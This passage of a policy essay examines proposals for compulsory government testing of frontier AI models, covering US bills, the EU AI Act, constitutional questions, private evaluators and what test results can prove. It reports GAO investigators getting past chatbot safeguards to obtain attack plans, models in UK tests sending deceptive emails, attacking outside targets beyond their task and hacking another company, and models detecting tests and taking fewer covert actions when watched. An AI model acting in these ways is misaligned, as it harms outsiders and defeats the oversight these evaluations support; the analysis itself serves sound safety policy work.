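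Developers would have to take part in the programme and supply whatever material the secretary needed, including the code, training data and weights. The department could therefore demand the complete model. The term "developer" covers anyone who takes steps to begin a large training run, so these duties could start before a finished model existed. Nobody could deploy a covered system, or publish its weights, without complying. The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. The minimum could ruin a start-up but might not deter a company with billions in revenue.

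The department would test for many dangers, including weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, "scheming" (in which a system deceives the people who run it) and significant erosion of healthy labour markets. It would then give the developer a formal report, which the June order does not guarantee.

However, the bill makes release depend on cooperation, not on test results. A developer that supplied everything required could lawfully release a model that had failed every test, while one that refused to hand over the weights of a harmless model could not release it. This makes more sense given the bill's stated purpose of providing Congress with evidence for later decisions. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.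 The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the proposal a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to turn into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong for a temporary programme, but the bill requires the department to plan for such regulation.

The Senate bill does not fully address the weaknesses of voluntary testing. It contains no deadline for reviewing a model, no appeal procedure and no new money. It also leaves unclear whether a developer counts as taking part before the department finishes its tests. If so, the developer can release the model before anyone knows the results. If not, a slow department could delay the release indefinitely.

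### What are the chances of either bill passing?

Congress has not come close to passing either bill. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The House referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

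Other AI bills have got further but have also stalled, and most take a different approach. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from a bipartisan package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the government test frontier systems, including in classified settings, but through voluntary agreements. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make review compulsory but leave it to independent verification organisations.

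The November elections improved the odds of a law requiring examination. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in a full House. Trump has so far chosen a voluntary scheme, so a compulsory one would need either his signature or many Republican votes. Hawley's and Lawler's names on the two bills suggest that some Republicans would vote for one.

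### What the EU can already demand

The European Union has gone furthest in making examination a legal procedure. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can adjust this threshold itself and can designate models below it, so it has more room to keep up with the technology than the energy secretary would have under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

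An examination normally begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand.

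Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

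For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through an ordinary software interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the human-written program that trains or runs a model. It is separate from the weights, which Article 92 does not mention by name. "Further appropriate technical means" might cover the weights, but a developer could argue that inspecting them on its premises would be appropriate and that taking a copy would not.

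If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses information, access or corrective measures up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

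Article 94 gives developers procedural rights borrowed from the EU's product-safety law. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how the company can challenge it. It must usually give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, though in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

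Article 78 lets officials ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code and to delete the data when they no longer need it. These rules are much firmer than the June order's promise of terms to be negotiated later. But a developer can't easily check whether someone has deleted a file on the Commission's computers, so it has to trust officials to follow the rules. Articles 91 and 92 do not require the Commission to announce a request or an evaluation, so outsiders may not find out how it uses these powers in a particular case.

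The AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not apply to AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The AI Office therefore can't use it to inspect a targeting system built only for an army. A national intelligence agency that examines a commercial model for its own purposes acts under its own country's law, which may protect the developer much less than the Act does.

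European law also does less than Gottheimer's bill to ensure that models are examined early. It does not require developers to get the Office's approval or wait a set period before releasing a model. The Office can order a model off the market after finding a danger, but that would be too late for an open-weight model.

### Could the agencies review every model in time?

A practical objection to compulsory review is that governments don't have enough qualified staff. Whether this is true depends heavily on what counts as a new model. If six developers each submitted four models or major updates a year, the agency would have 24 reviews to do. At 30 days each, an average of two would be under way at once (24 × 30 ÷ 365), or four if every review took the full 60 days. If the regulations treated monthly updates as substantial modifications, there would be 72 reviews a year, with an average of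 six to twelve under way at once. Rivals also tend to release models close together, so the number would be higher in the busiest weeks.

The lower figures look manageable, since even CAISI, with its small budget, had completed more than 40 evaluations of various kinds by May 2026. The higher figures would require a much larger organisation. The definition of a substantial modification therefore affects the workload at least as much as the number of companies does.

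Doing each review well is harder. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations. But in that time the NSA would have to cover three types of weapon as well as hacking, and its expertise is mainly in hacking. It would need help from other agencies and from people with security clearances who understand both machine learning and a subject such as pathogens. Private companies compete for the same people. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He may be right, but the government may lack the capacity too.

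More money would help. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft of the act, a package that Obernolte and Trahan later split up, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times CAISI's present budget, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and CAISI relies on voluntary testing. The government also needs people who can act on the results. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million for CISA to fill critical posts, which would help it warn hospitals and water companies about what a new model can do.

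A shortage of staff would mean that models went on sale with their reviews unfinished under the American AI Security Act, and could cause open-ended delays under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The EU's AI Office can instead read the documents first and save full evaluations for the models that worry it most. It will miss some dangers this way, but a backlog does not automatically release a model or block one.

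An American law could combine this approach with review before release. Every developer would have to submit its documents and test results, and the agency would choose a few models to examine in depth. A developer would not know beforehand whether its model would be chosen, so it would have a reason to test honestly even if the agency could staff only five or six full reviews a year. The staffing objection is therefore a good argument against thoroughly reviewing every update, but a much weaker one against letting the agency compel a review.

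## The case for narrow state access and independent testers

Another group of critics thinks that an agency with the powers in Gottheimer's bill could be as dangerous as the models it examines. Few of them have set out a complete alternative, but most of their arguments support limiting the state to tests that nobody else can run, such as classified questions about nuclear weapons. The state would run these tests on the developer's machines without copying the model, and private evaluators would do the rest of the testing.

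These critics rarely object to testing itself. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with advanced hacking skills before release is reasonable in principle. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the June order for rejecting mandatory licences. He and others worry about how officials could use the position testing gives them.

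### How an examiner becomes a licensor

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, and officials can delay its release by a month. The developer would rather accept any demand, even one unrelated to safety, that costs less than $1 billion than wait. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions in this way. It cites China, where a light registration scheme for algorithms became a licensing system because regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety.

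Secret criteria make improper demands harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell an honest refusal from a political one. If the standard is public, both the company that fails and a judge can compare the result with it. De Mooy would limit officials to a short list of possible decisions, ranging from full release to restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. If officials didn't decide in time, the developer would be free to release the model.

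Many critics think the export-control order against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 proved them right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary testing programme had become involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also called the administration's actions a licensing regime in effect, although no single step created one. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties legal institute, thought the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

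However, the ban is weaker evidence against testing than it looks. Officials could have used export-control law without ever testing a model, so narrower test access would not have removed that power. Testing could still make such bans more common, because it gives officials early notice of a model and a finding to cite. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed the order partly because its benchmark could support a mandatory system later. Supporters and opponents of licensing therefore agree that the benchmark might lead to a mandatory system.

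Copies of the weights could also leak. If, for illustration, each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of five copies leaked would be nearly 5% (1 − 0.99^5). The NSA has lost control of valuable secrets before. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, cites EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that criminals and hostile states later used.

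### Who objects, and to what

Civil-liberties groups worry mainly about harm to the public. Guariglia, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told a House subcommittee that cooperation between AI companies and security agencies could combine corporate secrecy with government secrecy. People harmed by a system's mistakes might then be unable to find out how it worked, or even that the government had used it. He also fears surveillance, because a model could infer from someone's browsing and phone location that they belong to a mosque, and could do this for millions of people.

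One objection to the June order, published in Tech Policy Press, is that it gives the government privileged access to systems trained on ordinary people's data without mentioning privacy or civil liberties. This objection applies more to using a model than to testing it, since a hacking benchmark reveals very little about any particular citizen. But an agency that kept a copy of the model after the test would have the surveillance tool that Guariglia describes.

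Free-market groups, including Koopman's Abundance Institute, Thierer's R Street Institute, ICLE and the Cato Institute, are more concerned about licensing and favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that compulsory approval would punish companies out of political favour, and thinks retaliation is especially likely against a product that can create expressive content. Thierer points out, in an article reposted by Encode, that America has usually let computing products go on sale and imposed penalties if they caused harm. That approach works well for harms a company can repair or pay for, but much less well for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because no penalty can undo the deaths.

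AI companies have different views. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the complaints that Nolan reported came from smaller and open-source developers, who fear that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private. Part of their problem is that they have too little contact with the state.

The groups also disagree about secrecy. Guariglia criticises both excessive classification and excessive protection of companies' commercial information, and wants Congress and the public to learn much more. A developer guarding its training methods wants less disclosure. Both could oppose letting the NSA keep a copy of the weights, but they would disagree about what an evaluator should publish.

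### Is testing a taking of trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause stops the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on how it applies to trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later let the EPA disclose much of such data to the public and use it when considering rivals' applications.

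The Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Clause if state law treats them as property. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no promise to keep the safety data secret, so using or disclosing it was not a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies had designated as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
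- After that, the law told companies how the EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data on those terms could not complain when the EPA followed them.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was compensation, and the Court held that the trial judge had been wrong to block the EPA from acting.

The Takings Clause is therefore unlikely to stop the government from testing models. If officials test a model and keep the results confidential, the developer's secrets remain as valuable as before. A developer has a much better claim if the government promises confidentiality and then gives the secrets to a rival or publishes them. It may also have a claim if an agency keeps the weights for a use the agreement ruled out. But a developer that won would probably get compensation, and the testing programme would continue.

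A developer should therefore get the promise in writing. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets without authority, was not a promise of confidentiality. It reasoned that a company in a long-regulated industry could expect the government to favour disclosure one day. Justice O'Connor found this puzzling in her partial dissent, reproduced by the O'Connor Institute. The majority's reasoning also fits AI poorly, because the AI industry has little history of federal regulation.

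Compulsory submission would raise a harder question. In *Monsanto*, the Court treated permission to sell pesticides as a benefit that the government could exchange for data. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins the same way, and said that *Monsanto*, a case about hazardous substances, was hardly relevant. A court would probably treat a model that can attack power grids more like a pesticide than like raisins. *Horne* may help developers more if officials demand a permanent copy of the weights, since the government there had demanded part of the crop itself. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that hands over a copy keeps the original.

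Laws that require publication are more vulnerable to takings challenges. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that weights lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents cover few of the improvements behind AI progress. Developers therefore rely on trade secrecy, and they lose that protection once the information is public. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid, and Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets.

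xAI tried a similar argument in December 2025 against a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. Two months later the company agreed to let CAISI test its unreleased models. It apparently found confidential testing easier to accept than publication.

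### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, including some computer code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They also expect it to protect text that people create with a model, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

Their argument about weights relies on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a licensing rule that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The trial court accepted that the program communicated ideas to other researchers. On appeal, the judges did not extend speech protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Weights look more like object code, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn the author's opinions. A developer could reply that it makes expressive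 choices when it trains a model to answer in a particular way. *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, so the question is open.

A test doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so the First Amendment is a poor argument against testing alone. The amendment becomes relevant when a developer must wait for permission to release a model. American courts are suspicious of "prior restraints", restrictions imposed before the speech takes place. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to be more tolerant of an approval system for models, provided it has proper procedures.

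The Supreme Court set out what such procedures should look like in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly and, to ban a film, had to go to court and justify its decision. Gottheimer's bill has a deadline, but it appears to leave any challenge to the developer. A secret review with no deadline would be much harder to defend. If courts decide that weights aren't speech, these safeguards may not apply to a review of a model's hacking ability. They would still be important if officials reviewed a model's opinions.

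### When would an inspection need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. It does not prevent tests that the developer has agreed to, though that consent does not extend to copying whatever the tester finds. It also does not usually stop officials from using a public chatbot. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not conducted a search, because he did what any customer could do.

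The state generally needs a warrant to enter a company's premises without its consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let workplace-safety inspectors enter businesses without one. But inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they chose businesses to inspect under a neutral plan. Closely regulated industries have weaker protection, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. AI development is unlikely to join them without a much longer history of regulation.

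Officials can demand records more easily. An agency's subpoena generally must be relevant, specific and not unreasonably burdensome, and the company must have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. Congress could therefore require developers to submit models for testing if it gave them notice and a chance to object before a judge. The Fourth Amendment would block surprise visits to a developer's offices without a warrant. A developer could also argue that a demand for the weights is too broad when officials could run the same test on the developer's machines.

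The Constitution therefore leaves Congress a lot of room to require testing. People who want to keep state access narrow will mostly have to get limits into statutes and contracts, or show that private testing works well enough.

### The White House Accord

Trump endorsed a version of private testing on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of checks, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

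1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
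4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In the third layer, an auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a company's policy allows the release of any model that breaks into a test network in fewer than half of its attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time could pass the audit, because the company measured it correctly and followed its policy. A government tester would judge whether 40% is acceptable. An evaluator could do that too, but the accord doesn't require it.

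The accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law over time. Some states have moved faster, with Illinois requiring safety audits and California creating a process for validating AI auditors.

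### What evaluators say about their access

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer contact with evaluators than the accord requires. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture in the company and give them access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar arrangement, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, stages that the government's August framework largely doesn't cover.

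Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to large companies under a separate business relationship, so a harsh report could damage its own partner. The companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

Outside evaluators currently get much less. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological knowledge, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that window, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how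 extensive they should be.

Evaluators can also depend on developers in less obvious ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies. But it disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs unreleased models and free computing power. It also shares offices with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and such conflicts are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

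### Can private testers replace the state?

Defenders of state testing reply that private evaluators usually lack security clearances, so they can't use the secret information that some tests depend on. This is a good reason for the government to run some tests, but not all of them. Private contractors already do a great deal of classified work, so officials could also clear a few evaluators to help.

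A more serious weakness is that evaluators need the developer's permission. A company can shorten the test, withhold the most dangerous version of a model or hire someone else next time. It can do some of this to CAISI too, but it can't replace CAISI with a more lenient evaluator. An article in Just Security argues that the main flaw in the June order is that it doesn't make pre-release review mandatory. The same criticism applies at least as strongly to the accord.

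Private testing may not be safer, either. Irregular, a company that ran a hacking test for Meta, misconfigured it and gave a Meta model access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems. State testers have made similar mistakes. UK AISI reported that during its own tests in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Both kinds of tester need strict controls on their test environments.

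Private testing would therefore work best with some legal backing. A statute could guarantee evaluators 20 working days, let a public body assign them to developers and stop a developer from dismissing one during a review. It could also require evaluators to report serious dangers to the government, which would not need a copy of the weights to act on them. The FRONTIER Act takes part of this approach by leaving compulsory reviews to independent organisations, and Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian agency to oversee the system. Many free-market critics would dislike the compulsion, but governments have good reason to keep testing models themselves if developers can still choose, limit and replace their evaluators.

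## What government tests of a model can show

Tests are better at revealing danger in an AI model than at ruling it out, though the arguments over who should examine models all assume that they can do both. A tester who gets dangerous help from a model has shown that the model can give it. Failing to get such help is weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because the tester may have asked badly or given up too soon, or the model may have detected the test.

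### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help with planning attacks. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had asked for the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the design. GAO identified the four most popular platforms as of April from usage statistics and consulted experts to choose two scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to kill many people with a bomb, and in the other, to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's product did what.

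The companies did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The investigators used the consumer products of the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Each platform at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past the safeguards every time and obtained the makings of a usable plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

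GAO did not publish its prompts or the instructions it obtained. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings at all.

An ordinary account gives the lowest level of access, but it suited GAO's purpose. Hassan wanted to know what a malicious member of the public could get from products already on sale. A test of a helpful-only model cannot show that, because the public has no access to that model.

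### Were the plans really usable?

GAO could not carry out the attacks, so it worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked those through research, surveillance, site visits and expert interviews. According to Walsh, a bomb squad commander confirmed that one device would have detonated. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the agency changed some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

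Some of the answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario produced no hallucinations. But GAO's results show that only those two platforms gave exact dates, so the wrong date seems to contradict him. He may have meant only the technical instructions.

The plans were also only partly the platforms' work, since investigators assembled them from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. The criticism is fair, because a professional investigator can notice and ask for missing parts of a plan that an amateur might miss. GAO replied that ChatGPT had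 eventually provided information someone could use in an attack, which is true but doesn't show how much the investigators added.

A bigger gap is that GAO did not compare what an attacker could do with and without AI. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO's acknowledgement that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet. GAO thought the danger was that AI produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and offered ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Anthropic objected that GAO could not say how much the AI helped without such a comparison. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work.

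Such a comparison would need many more people. Suppose half of amateurs could produce a usable plan in a day with a search engine, and 80% could with a chatbot. Researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would be expensive and unpleasant, but without something like it, "weeks or months" is an informed guess.

### How the companies replied

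All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google added that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. The finding therefore applies only to such accounts, though a terrorist in the United States could also buy one.

OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the prompts behind the three responses the company thought fell short of its policies. GAO did not verify any of this. The replay may also make Astra look safer than it is, because the prompts were written to get round the old model, and a real attacker who met a refusal would try something else.

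MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted three of Anthropic's points: the tests reflected a single point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and could not support a ranking of the platforms.

The companies' other defences mostly came late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. A suspension that late could still save lives if the company also called the police. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, which does little good once the user has read them, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

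### What four successes out of four prove

GAO ran one test on each of the four platforms and succeeded in all four. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled success rate still extends down to about 40%. If every test has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of four successes is *p*⁴. When *p* is 40%, that chance is about 2.6% (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026), close to the 2.5% that statisticians usually use to set the lower end of the interval.

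For a single platform, the evidence is far weaker. One success in one test puts the lower bound on the platform's failure rate at 2.5%. GAO could have gotten the same result from a platform that fails against one determined investigator in ten or from one that always fails. To show that one platform fails at least 90% of the time, GAO would have needed about 35 successes in 35 tests, because 0.9³⁵ is roughly 0.025. At up to 12 hours per test, that would take up to 420 hours per platform.

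These bounds account only for chance. They hold only if the four tests were a fair sample of some wider set of attempts. GAO chose the platforms for their popularity and the scenarios for their seriousness, so forty per cent is not an estimate of how often terrorists would succeed.

The number of attempts also matters. At one company, the investigators submitted more than 300 prompts. According to FedScoop, the company told GAO that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and others steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said the company was almost showing off its safeguards. But if each prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting past them, at least one of 300 prompts would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The safeguards could therefore usually work, as the company claimed, and still have failed in GAO's test.

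Persistence may also explain why other testers report lower rates. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help extremists who asked in the right way. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran a broader test than GAO. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that they posed as would-be attackers to ten chatbots, in scenarios ranging from school shootings to knife attacks. A wide survey is better than a long attempt on one product for comparing chatbots, but worse for finding out whether a product's safeguards can hold.

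GAO's basic finding still holds, because a single success is enough to prove that a product can fail. GAO had already warned in December 2025 that no generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The tests showed that misuse required only ordinary accounts and less than a day's work.

### What a clean result proves

Governments usually hope for the opposite result, in which the model does nothing wrong. Here the arithmetic is less kind. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (It puts the whole 5% on one side. Putting 2.5% there, as in the calculation for GAO, gives about 3.7/*n*.)

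After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. A government that needs to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would need about three million clean runs. It can't do that many in 30 days if each run takes hours and an expert has to read the result.

Running more tests also doesn't help if they leave out the prompts that would elicit the dangerous behavior. An agency that asks a model for help with a pathogen in 1,000 similar ways learns how it answers those requests, but little about how it would answer a cleverer one. Backdoors are hard to find by prompting for the same reason.

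The rule of three is still useful for deciding what an agency may claim. If an agency finds no failures in 300 runs, it can defensibly say that the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, but not that the model is safe.

### When a government's test harms outsiders

In UK AISI's tests in July 2026, models took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders, all on the live internet. These actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

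Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Counting runs makes more sense than counting actions, because one run that goes wrong can easily produce several actions. The figure pools different models and covers one set of tasks, so it does not predict how often the same models would do this for a paying customer. But it is alarming as a measure of risk from the tests themselves, because an agency that repeated the exercise could expect about ten more such runs if the rate stayed the same.

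Nobody can sue or prosecute a model, so responsibility has to fall on the developer or the tester. The developer trained the model, but the tester chose the task, connected the model to the internet and decided how closely to watch it. In most cases, then, it seems the tester should be held responsible. The developer would share the blame if it knew the model behaved this way and did not warn the agency.

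The law gives outsiders only partial help. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows similar claims but excludes discretionary decisions, and a government lawyer would argue that the design of a test is one of them. Hacking offences mostly require intent or at least recklessness, so a tester who had no reason to expect the model's behaviour has probably committed no crime. That defence gets weaker with each incident, because an agency that has seen models do this in 8% of runs can hardly call the next case unforeseeable.

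Victims also have to know who was responsible. UK AISI reported what had happened, but a person who received a deceptive email from a model in a classified American test might never find out where it came from. An agency could reduce the harm by cutting off outside connections unless a test needs them, having someone monitor the tests that use them, and telling anyone the model affects. It could also set aside money to compensate victims without requiring them to prove negligence.

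The safest method is to simulate the outside world. According to The Next Web, UK AISI did this in tests of GPT-6 Astra that it reported on 28 September, using a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

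We can learn more about how models differ from this comparison than from GAO's four tests. The percentages would fit, for example, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each. In that case, if the two models were equally prone to such attacks, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The result does not show how often the public version of Astra would behave this way, because OpenAI's classifiers might stop some of the attacks. If Astra realised that the targets were simulated, it might also have attacked them more freely than it would attack real ones.

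### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less while the tests lasted. A language model can similarly detect a test and change its behaviour, without anyone having programmed it to. Its training data includes descriptions of AI testing, and tests often look artificial. They may involve invented companies, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave.

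In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They gave models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In the same month, OpenAI and Apollo, the research group that also tested Sonnet 4.5, altered models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were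 being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested and more when they did not.

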